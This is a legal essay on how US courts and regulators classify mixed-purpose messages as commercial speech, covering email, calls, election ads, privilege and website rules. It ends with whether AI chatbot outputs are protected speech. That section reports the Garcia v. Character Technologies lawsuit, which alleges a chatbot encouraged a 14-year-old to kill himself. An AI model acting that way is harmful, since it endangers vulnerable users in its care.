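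Fundraising seems weak evidence that a message is commercial. Most campaigning charities raise money by telling donors about their campaigns, and *Riley* gave charitable appeals full protection. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless relied on fundraising in *First Resort v. Herrera* (2017), a case about advertisements for free medical services. It reasoned that the advertisements helped the organisation attract patients and raise funds, some of which paid for more advertisements.

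A state judge in California now has far more evidence to consider. In 2023, California sued Heartbeat International and RealOptions, a chain of pregnancy centres, for false advertising. The state wants $20 million in penalties, according to Hwang's *Can you legally 'reverse' an abortion?* (2026). The defendants argue that false advertising law does not apply to free services and that their work is protected speech. The two sides presented evidence over six weeks, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement Following Conclusion of Evidence* (2026). They made their closing arguments on 17 September 2026, and the judge had not ruled when Hwang's article appeared four days later. Pregnancy centres have won again in New York, where a court let 12 of them continue making referrals while a lawsuit proceeds, as Decision Magazine's *Federal Court Sides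 With Pro-Lifers on Ads for Abortion Pill Reversals* (2026) reported in November.

### A supermarket congratulates Michael Jordan

The design of a message can also be evidence of its purpose. When the basketball player Michael Jordan entered the sport's Hall of Fame in 2009, the publisher of *Sports Illustrated* produced a special issue about him and offered the Chicago supermarket chain Jewel-Osco a free page in return for stocking it. Jewel used the page to congratulate Jordan. The text praised him as a Chicagoan who had been "just around the corner" for years. Below it, Jewel put its logo, its slogan, "Good things are just around the corner", and a pair of basketball shoes with Jordan's number. The page mentioned no groceries or prices.

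Jordan sued for $5 million, saying that Jewel had used his identity for its own commercial benefit. The district judge decided that the page was noncommercial, partly because readers would struggle to say what it was inviting them to buy. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously reversed. In *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores, Inc* (2014), Judge Diane Sykes conceded that the words alone were a tribute, but she classified the page as image advertising, which promotes a brand without offering any particular product. She wrote that it invited people to buy whatever they needed from a grocery store.

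Some of Sykes's evidence came from the page itself, where the logo was in the middle, in larger type than anything else, and the slogan reappeared in the congratulations. The rest came from Jewel's records and staff. The company had given up floor space in its shops in exchange for the page, marketing employees had called it a "great offer", and the copywriter had complained that repeating the slogan was "too selly". Jewel pointed out that it also ran pages congratulating local community groups. Sykes answered that a famous athlete doesn't need the publicity and that his identity has commercial value.

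The copywriter's remark is more persuasive than the size of the logo, because it shows how someone who worked on the page understood it. Without such evidence, image advertising is a very broad category, since almost anything admirable a company says in public may improve its reputation and so its sales. Sykes recognised the problem and said a company can use its logo or slogan without turning a message into commercial speech, but she tied the decision to this particular page. A bank that congratulated a local Nobel laureate, with a small logo at the bottom, still couldn't be sure how a court would classify the message.

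### Speaker, audience and content in the Nike case

Nike's statements about its factories were harder to classify than Jewel's page, because they contained factual claims about a subject of public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court decided by four votes to three that they were commercial speech. Justice Joyce Kennard's majority opinion set out three elements for deciding whether false advertising laws can apply to a statement:

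- **Speaker:** usually someone who makes or sells goods or services, or who speaks for such a business.
- **Audience:** usually actual or potential customers, or people such as reporters and reviewers who are likely to influence customers.
- **Content:** factual claims about the speaker's own business, products or services, made to promote sales.

The court concluded that all three elements were present. Nike sold shoes and sports clothing. It had written to university presidents and athletic directors, whose institutions buy a lot of both. It had also described wages and conditions in the factories that made its products, and it was in a good position to check those facts.

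An advantage of this test is that a court can establish who spoke and to whom without examining anyone's motives. But the third element does depend on motive, because the claims must have been made to promote sales. The court did not need to investigate this because the case had not reached trial. The judges had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true, including the allegation that Nike had made the statements to protect its sales.

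Justice Ming Chin, dissenting, objected that Nike's critics could speak freely while Nike risked liability whenever it answered them. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, also dissenting, argued that the commercial and public parts of Nike's statements couldn't be separated, because its labour practices were themselves the public issue. Kennard replied that nothing had forced Nike to combine facts about its own factories with opinions about globalisation. That answer works for a press release that contains both, but not for a single sentence about factory wages.

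When the US Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2003, Justice Stevens explained that the California judgment wasn't final and that Kasky, who claimed no injury of his own, probably had no standing to sue in federal court. He also thought a full factual record would make the constitutional questions easier to decide. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, wanted to decide the case at once because companies might stop commenting on public controversies while they waited for a ruling. The parties settled a few months later, before any court had heard evidence about why Nike made the statements. Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories.

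### When a court will divide a message

Courts disagree about what makes two kinds of speech "inextricably intertwined". Sykes took the strict view that the phrase applies only when the speaker cannot separate them, either legally or in practice. Jewel could have congratulated Jordan without advertising its shops, so it couldn't use the tribute to protect the rest of the page.

She also criticised a 2001 Ninth Circuit decision about a magazine's fashion feature. The magazine had altered stills from famous films so that the actors seemed to be wearing current designer clothes. Dustin Hoffman sued over an altered still of him in *Tootsie*, and the Ninth Circuit protected the whole article because its commercial aspects were entwined with humour and comment on films. Sykes thought this was a mistake, since the magazine could have published a fashion article without using the actors. She was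 right if *Fox* is the standard, but the Ninth Circuit was asking something closer to whether the article would still be the same work without its commercial aspects.

The same court was generous again in *Dex Media West v. Seattle* (2012), the Yellow Pages case. Seattle required the publishers to get a licence, pay a fee for each directory they delivered and publicise a register residents could use to opt out of delivery. The district court had treated the directories as commercial speech and ruled for the city. The Ninth Circuit found that the directories as a whole were not commercial speech, and that the publishers' profit motive was not enough to make them so.

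Seattle objected that the publishers could have separated the advertisements from the rest. The court rejected this argument, citing its comparison to newspapers, and applied strict scrutiny. The ordinance failed because the city had less restrictive ways to reduce waste, such as relying on the publishers' own opt-out system.

Nine years later, the Ninth Circuit did divide the NutriSearch guide. Lee noted that one section gave general information about supplements and another gave ratings. Since NutriSearch could have published them separately, the first section did not protect the second. But the Yellow Pages publishers could also have printed their listings and advertisements separately, although the listings might not have paid for themselves.

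Disguise explains some of the difference, because readers could see which parts of the Yellow Pages were advertisements but allegedly couldn't do so in the guide. The better explanation may be that the laws regulated different things. Seattle's fee applied to the whole directory, so the city could not restrict the advertisements without also restricting the listings. Ariix objected only to particular claims, and a court could act on those without restricting the information about vitamins. On this view, a court should divide a message when the law affects only one part of it.

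### What the judges knew besides the text

Payment was the most useful evidence in these cases, but it seldom settled a classification alone. Burns and Lee considered largely the same payments but disagreed about whether they were fees for speeches or for ratings. An alleged conversation about what the money was for made the difference in 2023. Jewel's page involved no payment in money, so Sykes had to infer its purpose from a trade of floor space and from what employees had said about it.

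When the wording of a message didn't reveal its purpose, context helped. It mattered that Nike wrote to people who bought sports clothing, and that the New York groups referred women to a treatment they didn't sell. Both facts were easy to establish because an identifiable speaker had sent a fixed message to a known audience. The judges could also rely on the parties to find evidence, such as the supermarket copywriter's opinion that appears in a federal judgment. In US civil cases, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath.

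Different results therefore don't always mean courts disagreed about the law. In the Ariix and Nike cases, the judges had to accept one side's account as true. The judges in the New York case relied on a concession the attorney general had made for that stage of the case. NIFLA could lose there on a fuller record, and NutriSearch could still win at trial.

Collecting such a record takes years. Jewel's page appeared in 2009, and the appeals court classified it in 2014. California sued Heartbeat International in 2023 and finished presenting its evidence in July 2026. Ariix sued in 2017, and in 2023 the court was still deciding whether its allegations, if true, would be enough.

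## Written tests for mixed emails, calls, election ads and legal advice

Lawsuits over motive are far too slow for email, because one retailer may send millions of messages that both confirm an order and advertise something. Congress and federal agencies have therefore written tests that a sender can apply before sending anything, and judges have written similar tests for election ads and lawyers' correspondence. Each test allows some evidence of purpose and excludes the rest. Which evidence it allows largely determines how predictable the test is and how people get around it.

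### Email: the subject line and the opening

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 applies mainly to emails whose "primary purpose" is to promote a commercial product or service. Senders must identify these emails as advertisements, give a postal address and let recipients opt out of further marketing. Each email that breaks the law can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) compliance guide. Congress gave the FTC a year to write criteria for determining an email's primary purpose.

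The FTC's procedure appears in eCFR's *§ 316.3 Primary purpose*. A sender applies it like this:

1. Sort the content into three kinds. Commercial content promotes a product or service. "Transactional or relationship" content comes from a closed list that includes order confirmations, recall notices and account statements. Anything else, such as news or a poem, is "other" content.
2. If the message has only commercial content, its primary purpose is commercial. If it has only transactional content, its primary purpose is transactional and most of the Act doesn't apply.
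3. If the message mixes commercial content with either of the other kinds, read the subject line. The message is commercial if a reasonable recipient would probably conclude from that line that it contains an advertisement.
4. If the subject line passes and the message has transactional content, look at the beginning of the body. The message is commercial unless the transactional content appears there "in whole or in substantial part".
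5. If the subject line passes and the rest of the message is only "other" content, consider the whole body. The message is commercial if a reasonable recipient would probably think that advertising is its main purpose. Relevant factors include where the advertising is, how much of the message it takes up, and how colour, graphics and type draw attention to it.

Suppose a shop sends an email with the subject line "Your order is confirmed". The body begins "Your blue kettle will arrive on Thursday" and ends "Take 20% off our mugs until Sunday". The subject line mentions no offer and the confirmation comes first, so the email is transactional. The shop can send it without an opt-out link, even to a customer who has opted out of marketing. If the shop moves the sentence about mugs to the top, the email fails step 4 and becomes commercial, although the body contains the same words. If the shop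 instead keeps the original order but changes the subject line to "Your order is confirmed, plus 20% off mugs", the email fails step 3. The shop's reasons for writing are the same in all three versions.

Step 4 is less clear than this example suggests. When the FTC explained the rule in the Federal Register (2005), it said that "substantial" referred to the nature of the content, not its length. A bank could put a customer's current balance at the top and the recent transactions below an advertisement, but the words "Your account" alone at the top would not be enough. In its current guide, however, the FTC tells businesses that an email is commercial if most of the transactional part doesn't come at the beginning. An email that opens with a balance, moves on to a loan offer and ends with forty transactions is transactional under the 2005 explanation but probably commercial under the guide.

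Banks, card companies and marketers had asked the FTC to consider the sender's intent instead. Many proposed a "but for" test, under which a message would be commercial only if the company would not have sent it without the advertising. The FTC objected that investigators can't see into a sender's mind. The test would also have created a large loophole, because companies have to send bills anyway and could attach any amount of advertising to them. One trade group pointed out that even a newsletter full of news could count as commercial under the test, because many publishers could not afford to send theirs without advertising.

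The FTC answered that the Act refers to the purpose of the message, not of the sender. This is odd if taken literally, because an email has no aims, but it let the FTC ask instead how a reasonable recipient would understand the message, which it could judge from the text. The FTC had fairly thin evidence for relying on the subject line. The advertising company DoubleClick had submitted data in which a third of recipients called the subject line the most important factor in deciding whether to open emails they had agreed to receive. But DoubleClick had used the data to argue that people rely more on the sender's name.

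The FTC deliberately made step 5 vaguer than step 4. Spammers often padded their advertisements with quotations or random words, and the FTC imagined a message that began with a Shakespearean sonnet and ended with a one-line link to a commercial website. A test based on the order of the content would have classified that message as noncommercial. A test based on a fixed proportion would have been just as easy to evade, since the spammer could add more noncommercial text. The FTC used the more mechanical test for transactional messages because their senders already have a relationship with the recipient, and it saw little risk that they would abuse the test.

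A company can still abuse the test by opening with one true sentence about an order and following it with three screens of offers. Customers see the delivery date first, as the FTC wanted, but those who have opted out of marketing will still get it. Under the Federal Register explanation, subscription newsletters can lose their transactional status if advertising overwhelms the content the subscriber asked for, but there is no comparable limit for order confirmations.

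A company can also describe an advertisement as account information. In 2023 the FTC announced that Experian Consumer Services, which gives people access to their credit reports, would pay $650,000 to settle charges that it had done this. Its emails carried a notice that they contained "important information about your account", but the FTC alleged that they promoted Experian's services. Newby's *Remember the CAN-SPAM Act?* lists subject lines such as "Your Dark Web scan is available" and quotes a footer that read "This is not a marketing email". The dispute arose at step 1, deciding what counts as an advertisement, and the later steps don't help with that. Because the company settled, no judge decided whether the FTC was right.

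The FTC refused to make intent a factor in step 5, but added that a message is commercial if the sender deliberately designed it to look noncommercial. Applying this exception requires working out what the sender intended, and the senders it covers are the ones most likely to hide their intent.

### Calls and faxes: one marketing purpose is enough

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts prerecorded calls to homes and advertising by fax. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues rules under the Act, took a stricter view of mixed messages in 2003 than the FTC did two years later. It considered "dual purpose" calls, which combine customer service with marketing, such as a mortgage broker's call to tell clients that interest rates have fallen. The FCC decided that a call offering something for sale, immediately or in the future, is an advertisement even if its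 main purpose is customer service.

The Ninth Circuit's *Chesbro v. Best Buy Stores* (2012) shows how this works. Michael Chesbro bought a computer from the electronics chain Best Buy in 2008 and, according to the company, joined its Reward Zone programme, which gave members $5 towards future purchases for every $250 they spent. He then received several automated calls. One reminded him that his reward certificates were about to expire. Another came months after he had asked the company to stop its marketing calls. It announced changes to the programme, including a requirement that members make a purchase every 12 months to stay in it.

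Best Buy argued that these were courtesy calls and that the scripts mentioned no goods or services for sale. Judge John Noonan replied that the court would use "a measure of common sense". Customers could use the points only by buying more from Best Buy, so the calls encouraged them to shop there, and the other information in the calls did not change that. The only fact Noonan needed from outside the scripts was how the reward programme worked.

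Best Buy could probably have emailed the second script as a transactional message with the subject line "Changes to your membership", because the FTC's list of transactional content includes notices about changed membership terms. Treating calls more strictly is reasonable to some extent, since a ringing phone interrupts people more than an email does, but it also makes it harder for a company to warn customers that they are about to lose something.

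The FCC was more lenient about faxes than about calls. In a 2006 order, it said that a logo or slogan on an account statement does not make the fax an advertisement if its primary purpose is to give account information. It also accepted incidental advertising in genuine newsletters, which it said could be recognized by signs such as a regular schedule and text that changes with each issue. It was more suspicious of faxes offering free seminars, since these are often a pretext for selling something. The FCC treated mixed messages differently in calls and faxes even though it was interpreting the same statutory definition of an "unsolicited advertisement" for both.

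A company can't get around the FCC's approach by adding information to a sales call, but it may be able to by arranging for someone else to pay. Foodsmart called and texted James Hulce about nutrition services that were free to him because his publicly funded health plan covered them. In March 2025 the Seventh Circuit held, two to one, that these messages were not "telephone solicitations". Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment and Adopts Narrow Interpretation of “Telephone Solicitations”* (2025) explains that the court required a purpose of persuading someone to pay. Foodsmart had a business reason to recruit Hulce, as Best Buy did when it called Chesbro, but Hulce was not the person deciding whether to buy.

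Three months later, the Supreme Court's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025) weakened the FCC's control over such definitions. A subsidiary of McKesson, a healthcare company, had sent unsolicited fax advertisements to medical practices, including McLaughlin's. McLaughlin sued on behalf of all the recipients. While the case was pending, the FCC declared that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine" under the Act. The trial judge considered himself bound by this and ended the class action, which left McLaughlin with a claim for 12 faxes and $6,000. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Trial courts must now decide for themselves what the Act means, giving the FCC's view "appropriate respect".

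This matters for dual-purpose calls because the Ninth Circuit had deferred to the FCC's definition, which neither side had challenged. A judge today could reach the same conclusion only by interpreting the statute independently. The text gives that conclusion some support, since it does not let the FCC exempt commercial calls that "include the transmission of any unsolicited advertisement". That wording fits the view that including an advertisement in a service call is enough to make it count as advertising. The FCC's suspicion of free seminars has less basis in the text and so may be easier to challenge.

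Early rulings on text messages have been mixed. The law firm Troutman (2025) reported that two federal courts reached opposite conclusions on the same day. Another firm, Kelley Drye, describes a Georgia judge who considered the question with "fresh eyes" in February 2026 and held that the ban on unwanted telephone calls did not cover texts, which did not exist when Congress passed the Act. In July, the Seventh Circuit similarly held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* (2026) that people cannot sue over texts under the Act's do-not-call provision. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”* notes that the FCC's contrary view did not control the outcome because of *McLaughlin*. In the states this court covers, a company can now avoid such lawsuits by sending the same sales pitch by text instead of calling.

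### Election ads: the speaker gets the benefit of the doubt

The test for election advertising gives the opposite answer in doubtful cases. A 2002 law barred unions and corporations, including many non-profits, from paying for broadcast ads that named a federal candidate in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the law for ads that asked people to vote for or against a candidate, and for ads that were the "functional equivalent" of this. It gave the example of an ad that condemned Jane Doe's record and told viewers to "call Jane Doe and tell her what you think".

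Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, wanted to run three ads in the summer of 2004 criticising senators who were blocking votes on judicial nominees. The ads asked people to tell Wisconsin's two senators to oppose the blocking. One of them, Russ Feingold, was running for re-election. The government argued that these were really campaign ads, and it had evidence from outside the ads themselves. The group had openly opposed Feingold, it timed the ads for the election rather than a Senate vote, and the ads sent people to a website with more pointed criticism.

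In the Supreme Court's *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life, Inc.* (2007), Chief Justice John Roberts set most of this evidence aside. Under his test, an ad is the functional equivalent of a request for votes only if it has no other reasonable interpretation, and courts should resolve doubts in the speaker's favor. The group's ads discussed a legislative issue and asked the public to contact officials about it. They did not mention the election, a party or an opponent, or comment on Feingold's character or fitness for office. A reasonable person could therefore understand them as ads about an issue, so the group had a right to run them.

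He had two practical reasons for ignoring intent. Examining intent would expose speakers to long and expensive litigation over their internal documents, which could deter them even if they eventually won. The group's own case, for example, was not decided until nearly three years after the election. An inquiry into intent could also make the same ad legal for one group and illegal for another.

Advertisers can easily pass the test. A group that wants to defeat a senator can choose a current issue, explain what the senator has done wrong and end with "call" instead of "vote". Justice David Souter, dissenting, thought any alert Wisconsin voter would have understood the ads as a reason to vote against Feingold. He may well have been right, but an ad passes if it can reasonably be read as something other than an appeal to vote for or against a candidate, even if that reading is less likely. The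 FTC's test for emails depends instead on what a reasonable recipient would think an email is probably for.

The Federal Election Commission expanded this short test into a regulation that the Supreme Court described in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) as a "two-part, 11-factor balancing test". In that case the Court applied Roberts's version to a film criticizing Hillary Clinton and found that the film could reasonably be interpreted only as an appeal to vote against her. The Court then struck down the restriction on corporate spending altogether, so whether a corporation could pay for such a film no longer depended on how the film was classified.

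### Lawyers' messages: "a" purpose or "the" purpose

Attorney-client privilege usually lets a client refuse to hand over confidential messages to and from a lawyer if their purpose was to get legal advice. It doesn't cover business advice from the same lawyer, but many messages contain both. For example, a company lawyer who comments on a proposed merger may discuss antitrust law and the price in one paragraph. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about how important the legal purpose has to be for the privilege to apply.

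*In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) concerned a defence contractor that had investigated possible fraud in its work for the US military in Iraq. A former employee, Harry Barko, sued and asked for the investigation's records. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them, reasoning that federal rules required contractors to have compliance programmes, so the company would have investigated even if it had not wanted legal advice. Marketers had urged the same "but for" reasoning on the FTC. In both settings, a company can nearly always point to another reason for sending or writing something, but here it worked against the company.

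The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. overruled the judge. Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the *McLaughlin* opinion for the Supreme Court, said that looking for the one primary purpose of a message with two overlapping purposes "can be an inherently impossible task". The court required only that legal advice be "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. The investigation met this standard even though the company also had to comply with regulations.

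In *In re Grand Jury* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states used a document's primary purpose to decide whether it was privileged. A grand jury in a criminal investigation had demanded documents from a company and from a law firm that gave tax advice and prepared tax returns. Legal advice about tax can be privileged, but ordinary tax return preparation generally isn't. The company and the firm wanted the court to protect any document created "because of" a need for legal advice. Judge Kenneth Lee, who had made motive the central question in the NutriSearch case earlier that year, rejected that test. He thought such a broad test would encourage companies to involve lawyers in every business decision to keep the records secret.

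Lee saw some merit in Kavanaugh's version but left open whether to adopt it, because he expected it to change the result only in very close cases and the documents before him were not close. His expectation may be right for tax returns, but it seems less likely to hold for internal investigations, in which a company often wants legal advice and an answer for its regulator about equally.

The Supreme Court agreed to settle the matter and heard arguments in January 2023. Justice Elena Kagan asked the law firm's lawyer about the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". Two weeks later the Court dismissed the case in a single sentence, saying only that it should not have agreed to hear it. The two approaches remain in force in different parts of the country, and a company with offices in both can't be sure which will apply to a memo when its lawyer writes it.

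Under either version, an executive can try the tactic that worried Lee, copying a lawyer into an email and adding "please advise". This is more likely to work under the "significant purpose" version. Judges respond by examining what the lawyer did, using job descriptions, sworn statements and sometimes a private reading of the document. They can also order a company to hand over a document with the legal parts blacked out, if those parts can be separated from the rest. These methods are practical for a few hundred disputed documents but would not be for a retailer's daily email.

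### Websites: counting content

A Texas law passed in 2023 requires a commercial website to verify its visitors' ages if more than one-third of its material is "sexual material harmful to minors". The fraction replaces a judgment about the site's purpose, since it separates pornography sites from sites that merely contain some pornography, such as large social networks. Louisiana had used the same fraction a year earlier, and Kansas later chose a quarter.

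The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, challenged the law. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld it 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny because he considered the burden on adults incidental to keeping children from material that the state may deny them. The dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny.

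The Court gave the threshold little attention. The challengers complained that children could still find pornography through search engines and on sites below the threshold. Thomas answered that Texas could reasonably regard a site with a higher proportion of sexual material as less suitable for children. This is a reason to have a threshold, but not to choose one-third over some other fraction. Neither the opinion nor the law explains how to measure the share. A site might count pages, files, minutes of video or what visitors actually watch, and a site with thousands of short text posts and a few hundred long videos could be far below the threshold by one measure and far above it by another.

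An operator could evade the threshold by adding thousands of cooking videos that nobody watches, or by moving some of the sexual material to a second site. The FTC had rejected a fixed proportion for email partly because senders could pad their messages in a similar way. Large pornography sites would need an enormous amount of padding, so the limit may work well enough for them. But a site near the one-third threshold could escape the duty to verify ages by making a small change to its content.

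Counting also leaves much to judgment. Someone must first decide which items are harmful to minors, which the law defines by whether an item appeals to a sexual interest, is offensive for minors and lacks serious value for them. Two people who agree on the fraction and the method of counting could still disagree about whether a film or a sex education page meets that definition.

### Predictability, evasion and outside evidence

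The tests compare roughly as follows.

| Test | How predictable it is | Easiest way around it | Evidence needed from outside the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with transactional content | High | Put one real order or account fact first | Whether the order or account exists |
| Email with other content | Moderate | Disguise the advertising as news | Little, unless the FTC alleges a disguise |
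| Dual-purpose calls | Fairly high, because most mixtures count as marketing | Get consent, or have someone else pay | How the offer works and what the recipient agreed to |
| Election ads | High for ads about a current issue | Replace "vote" with "call" | Very little |
| Legal advice | Low, especially under "the primary purpose" | Copy in a lawyer | Often a good deal about the lawyer's role |
| One-third of a website | High except near the limit | Add other material | The contents of the whole site |

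Predictable tests tend to be easy to evade, because evaders can follow the same instructions as honest senders. The FTC presented predictability as an advantage, saying senders can know and control in advance how the law will treat their messages. How much the evasion matters depends on what the evader has to change. A shop that moves its discount below the delivery date has made the email more useful to the customer, but a group that replaces "vote against" with "call" has barely changed the ad's effect on the election. The email test is better designed in this respect, because the easiest way to satisfy it achieves part of what the FTC wanted.

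Dual-purpose calls are a partial exception, since the FCC's approach is fairly predictable and callers can't evade it by adding non-sales content. In exchange, it accepts many false positives, including calls that customers would have wanted. The election test accepts false negatives instead. Each choice is defensible, because wrongly restricting a call at worst blocks a company's legitimate message, while wrongly banning a political ad silences a speaker just before a vote. The person claiming legal privilege normally has to prove it, so a document of uncertain purpose has to be disclosed to the other side.

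These tests are better at settling mixed purposes than ambiguous ones. If everyone agrees that one sentence in an email confirms an order and another offers a discount, the FTC's rule makes it quick to classify the email. But the rule doesn't settle whether "Your Dark Web scan is available" is a service notice or an advertisement. In that dispute, the FTC had to argue from the circumstances, as the judges did in the previous cases.

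## Whether the courts' tests work on AI outputs

Every message in the cases so far had a human author. Somebody at Youngs wrote *Plain Talk about Venereal Disease*, so the justices could start by asking what kind of speech it was. When a model writes the message, a court may first have to decide whether it is speech under the Constitution. If it isn't, a government can restrict it without passing strict or even intermediate scrutiny. A company would then gain nothing by adding health advice to an advertisement, because the advice would have no special protection either.

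### The dispute over whether outputs are speech

A 2023 essay by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made an early case for protecting AI outputs, based on the rights of the companies that make the models and of the people who read the outputs. A company decides what its model learns from, which requests it refuses and how it handles contested subjects, much as an editor does, so on this view the output is often the company's own speech. The readers' rights don't depend on that, because US courts protect people's interest in receiving ideas as well as expressing them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes Branum, a supporter of protection, as saying that without it a government could order chatbots to produce only answers that recognise two genders. This risk is probably the best reason to give outputs some protection, since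 it exists whoever counts as the speaker.

Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* takes the opposing view that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a chatbot produces text. A video game designer puts a particular story into the software, but a chatbot's maker builds it to produce almost anything, including opinions the maker has never considered or would reject. Salib compares the output to a child's remarks, which are not the parent's speech. The user isn't the speaker either, because people ask questions to get something they haven't already thought of. The model has no constitutional rights, and a corporation's rights derive from those of its people, none of whom said what the chatbot produced.

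Outputs would still have some protection. Salib accepts that users have an interest in listening to them and in using them as tools for their own speech, but courts apply milder tests than strict scrutiny to laws that burden listening or tools. Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, is mainly concerned in the article with leaving room for laws against catastrophic misuse of AI.

Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, argue that words are a person's speech only if that person knows what they have said when they say it. A programmer who writes fixed rules can predict what the program will do, but a machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples and works with probabilities. A platform that uses one to remove hate speech will inevitably publish some hate speech without knowing where. The paper is mostly about how platforms rank and remove posts, but its reasoning seems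 to apply at least as well to a chatbot, whose maker can't predict the wording of a reply.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that chatbot text isn't speech because nobody means anything by it, and that users generally have little or no right to receive something that isn't speech. They compare the text to paint accidentally spilled on a sheet of paper, which the First Amendment doesn't stop a police officer from throwing away. They also note that companies tend to disown outputs. Google, for example, tells business users that Gemini's suggestions don't represent its views. A company that later claimed such suggestions as its own protected speech might also have to accept liability for them.

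The paper's comparison of models to parrots understates what current systems can do, but the legal argument doesn't depend on it. A very capable system could still lack the kind of intention that courts have so far recognised only in people. The inference that listeners have no right to receive AI outputs because the outputs have no speaker is weaker. The Supreme Court began protecting advertising in the 1970s largely for the sake of consumers who wanted the information, so the lack of a speaker should matter less for advertising than for most other speech.

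Paid content also complicates the arguments against protection. Atkinson and colleagues accept that an output may be speech if the developer directs the model to produce that particular output. An instruction to recommend a named supplement to people who can't sleep comes close to this, but nobody told the model to choose the breathing exercise. The advertisement could then be the only part of the reply that counts as speech, although advertising received less protection than other speech in *Bolger* and *Fox*. Under Austin and Levy's proposed test, the answer might depend on whether the company inserts a stored slogan, whose words it knows, or has the model compose a sales pitch, whose words it doesn't know.

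### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first US case to test these arguments ended without resolving them. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself in 2024 after intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google. She alleged that a chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself and that the app's design was dangerous. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in central Florida, to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive.

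In May 2025 Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men it couldn't serve. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was at that stage. The defendants had compared their chatbot to characters in video games and to people on social media, but Conway replied that they had not explained *how* it resembled them. Courts protect video games because games communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue.

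Conway relied partly on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform makes any expressive choice of its own when it uses an AI tool to decide which posts are "hateful" and remove them. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that tool's decisions than like a message somebody had chosen. In a footnote citing a 1983 case about a talking cat, she rejected the idea that the chatbot itself had rights.

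Conway's ruling left open whether chatbot output is speech. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed to the words "at this stage", which defence lawyers could take as an invitation to try again later in the case. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had told the court that outputs lack human intent, but also that judges couldn't settle the First Amendment questions without examining the facts. Waiting was reasonable because how closely a company controls its model's output is partly a question of fact.

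The free speech group FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway had taken too narrow a view of expression and should not have relied on Barrett's opinion. It asked for immediate appellate review, arguing that early decisions about a new speech technology have lasting effects.

Conway also let the product liability claims continue so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. A court can then consider a design choice, such as the lack of age checks, without classifying any particular reply. But design isn't always easy to separate from expression. Garcia also complained that the company had programmed its characters to imitate human mannerisms, which users of a text chatbot encounter mainly through the words.

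The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

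No appeals court had ruled on the speech question by then, and Conway's preliminary view doesn't bind other judges. After the settlements, a commentary from AEI, a think tank, described the question as possibly the "ultimate issue" in such cases, since full protection would defeat most negligence claims. Its author believes the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Other courts may have to decide the question, because families are not the only ones suing. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging deceptive practices and harm to the state's residents. Full protection would matter less in a lawsuit over a paid product mention, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech even when a person writes it.

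### *Chiles v. Salazar* and conversation as treatment

The reply to the sleepless user might also count as treatment. Several states now restrict therapy by chatbots, and a defender of such a law could argue that it regulates health care and affects speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court considered that argument in March 2026, in a case about a human counsellor.

Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors, which it defined as any "practice or treatment" that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses no drugs or physical techniques, argued that the law violated her freedom of speech. The lower courts ruled that the law regulated professional conduct, so it needed only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

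In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the view that Colorado's law regulated conduct and restricted speech only incidentally. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles did nothing except speak, and that a state can't turn speech into conduct by calling it a "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality". A restriction on speech can be incidental to regulating conduct in two situations. The first is when the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, such as selling contraband. The second is when the law has nothing to do with the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone burning a flag. Colorado's law fitted neither description.

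The holding is narrower than these remarks about labels. The law let Chiles help a client accept being gay or undergo a gender transition, but not help a client who wanted to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. It therefore favoured one opinion over another, which the Court treats as the worst kind of speech restriction. The Court sent the case back for a stricter review of the law as it applied to Chiles's talk therapy. It did not question the ban on physical methods, which she had not challenged.

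Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed, but thought that a law restricting doctors' and counsellors' speech by subject, without taking sides, would be a "different and more difficult" case. Medical regulation constantly refers to what professionals say, often with no risk that the government is suppressing an idea, so the Court might review a neutral law less strictly.
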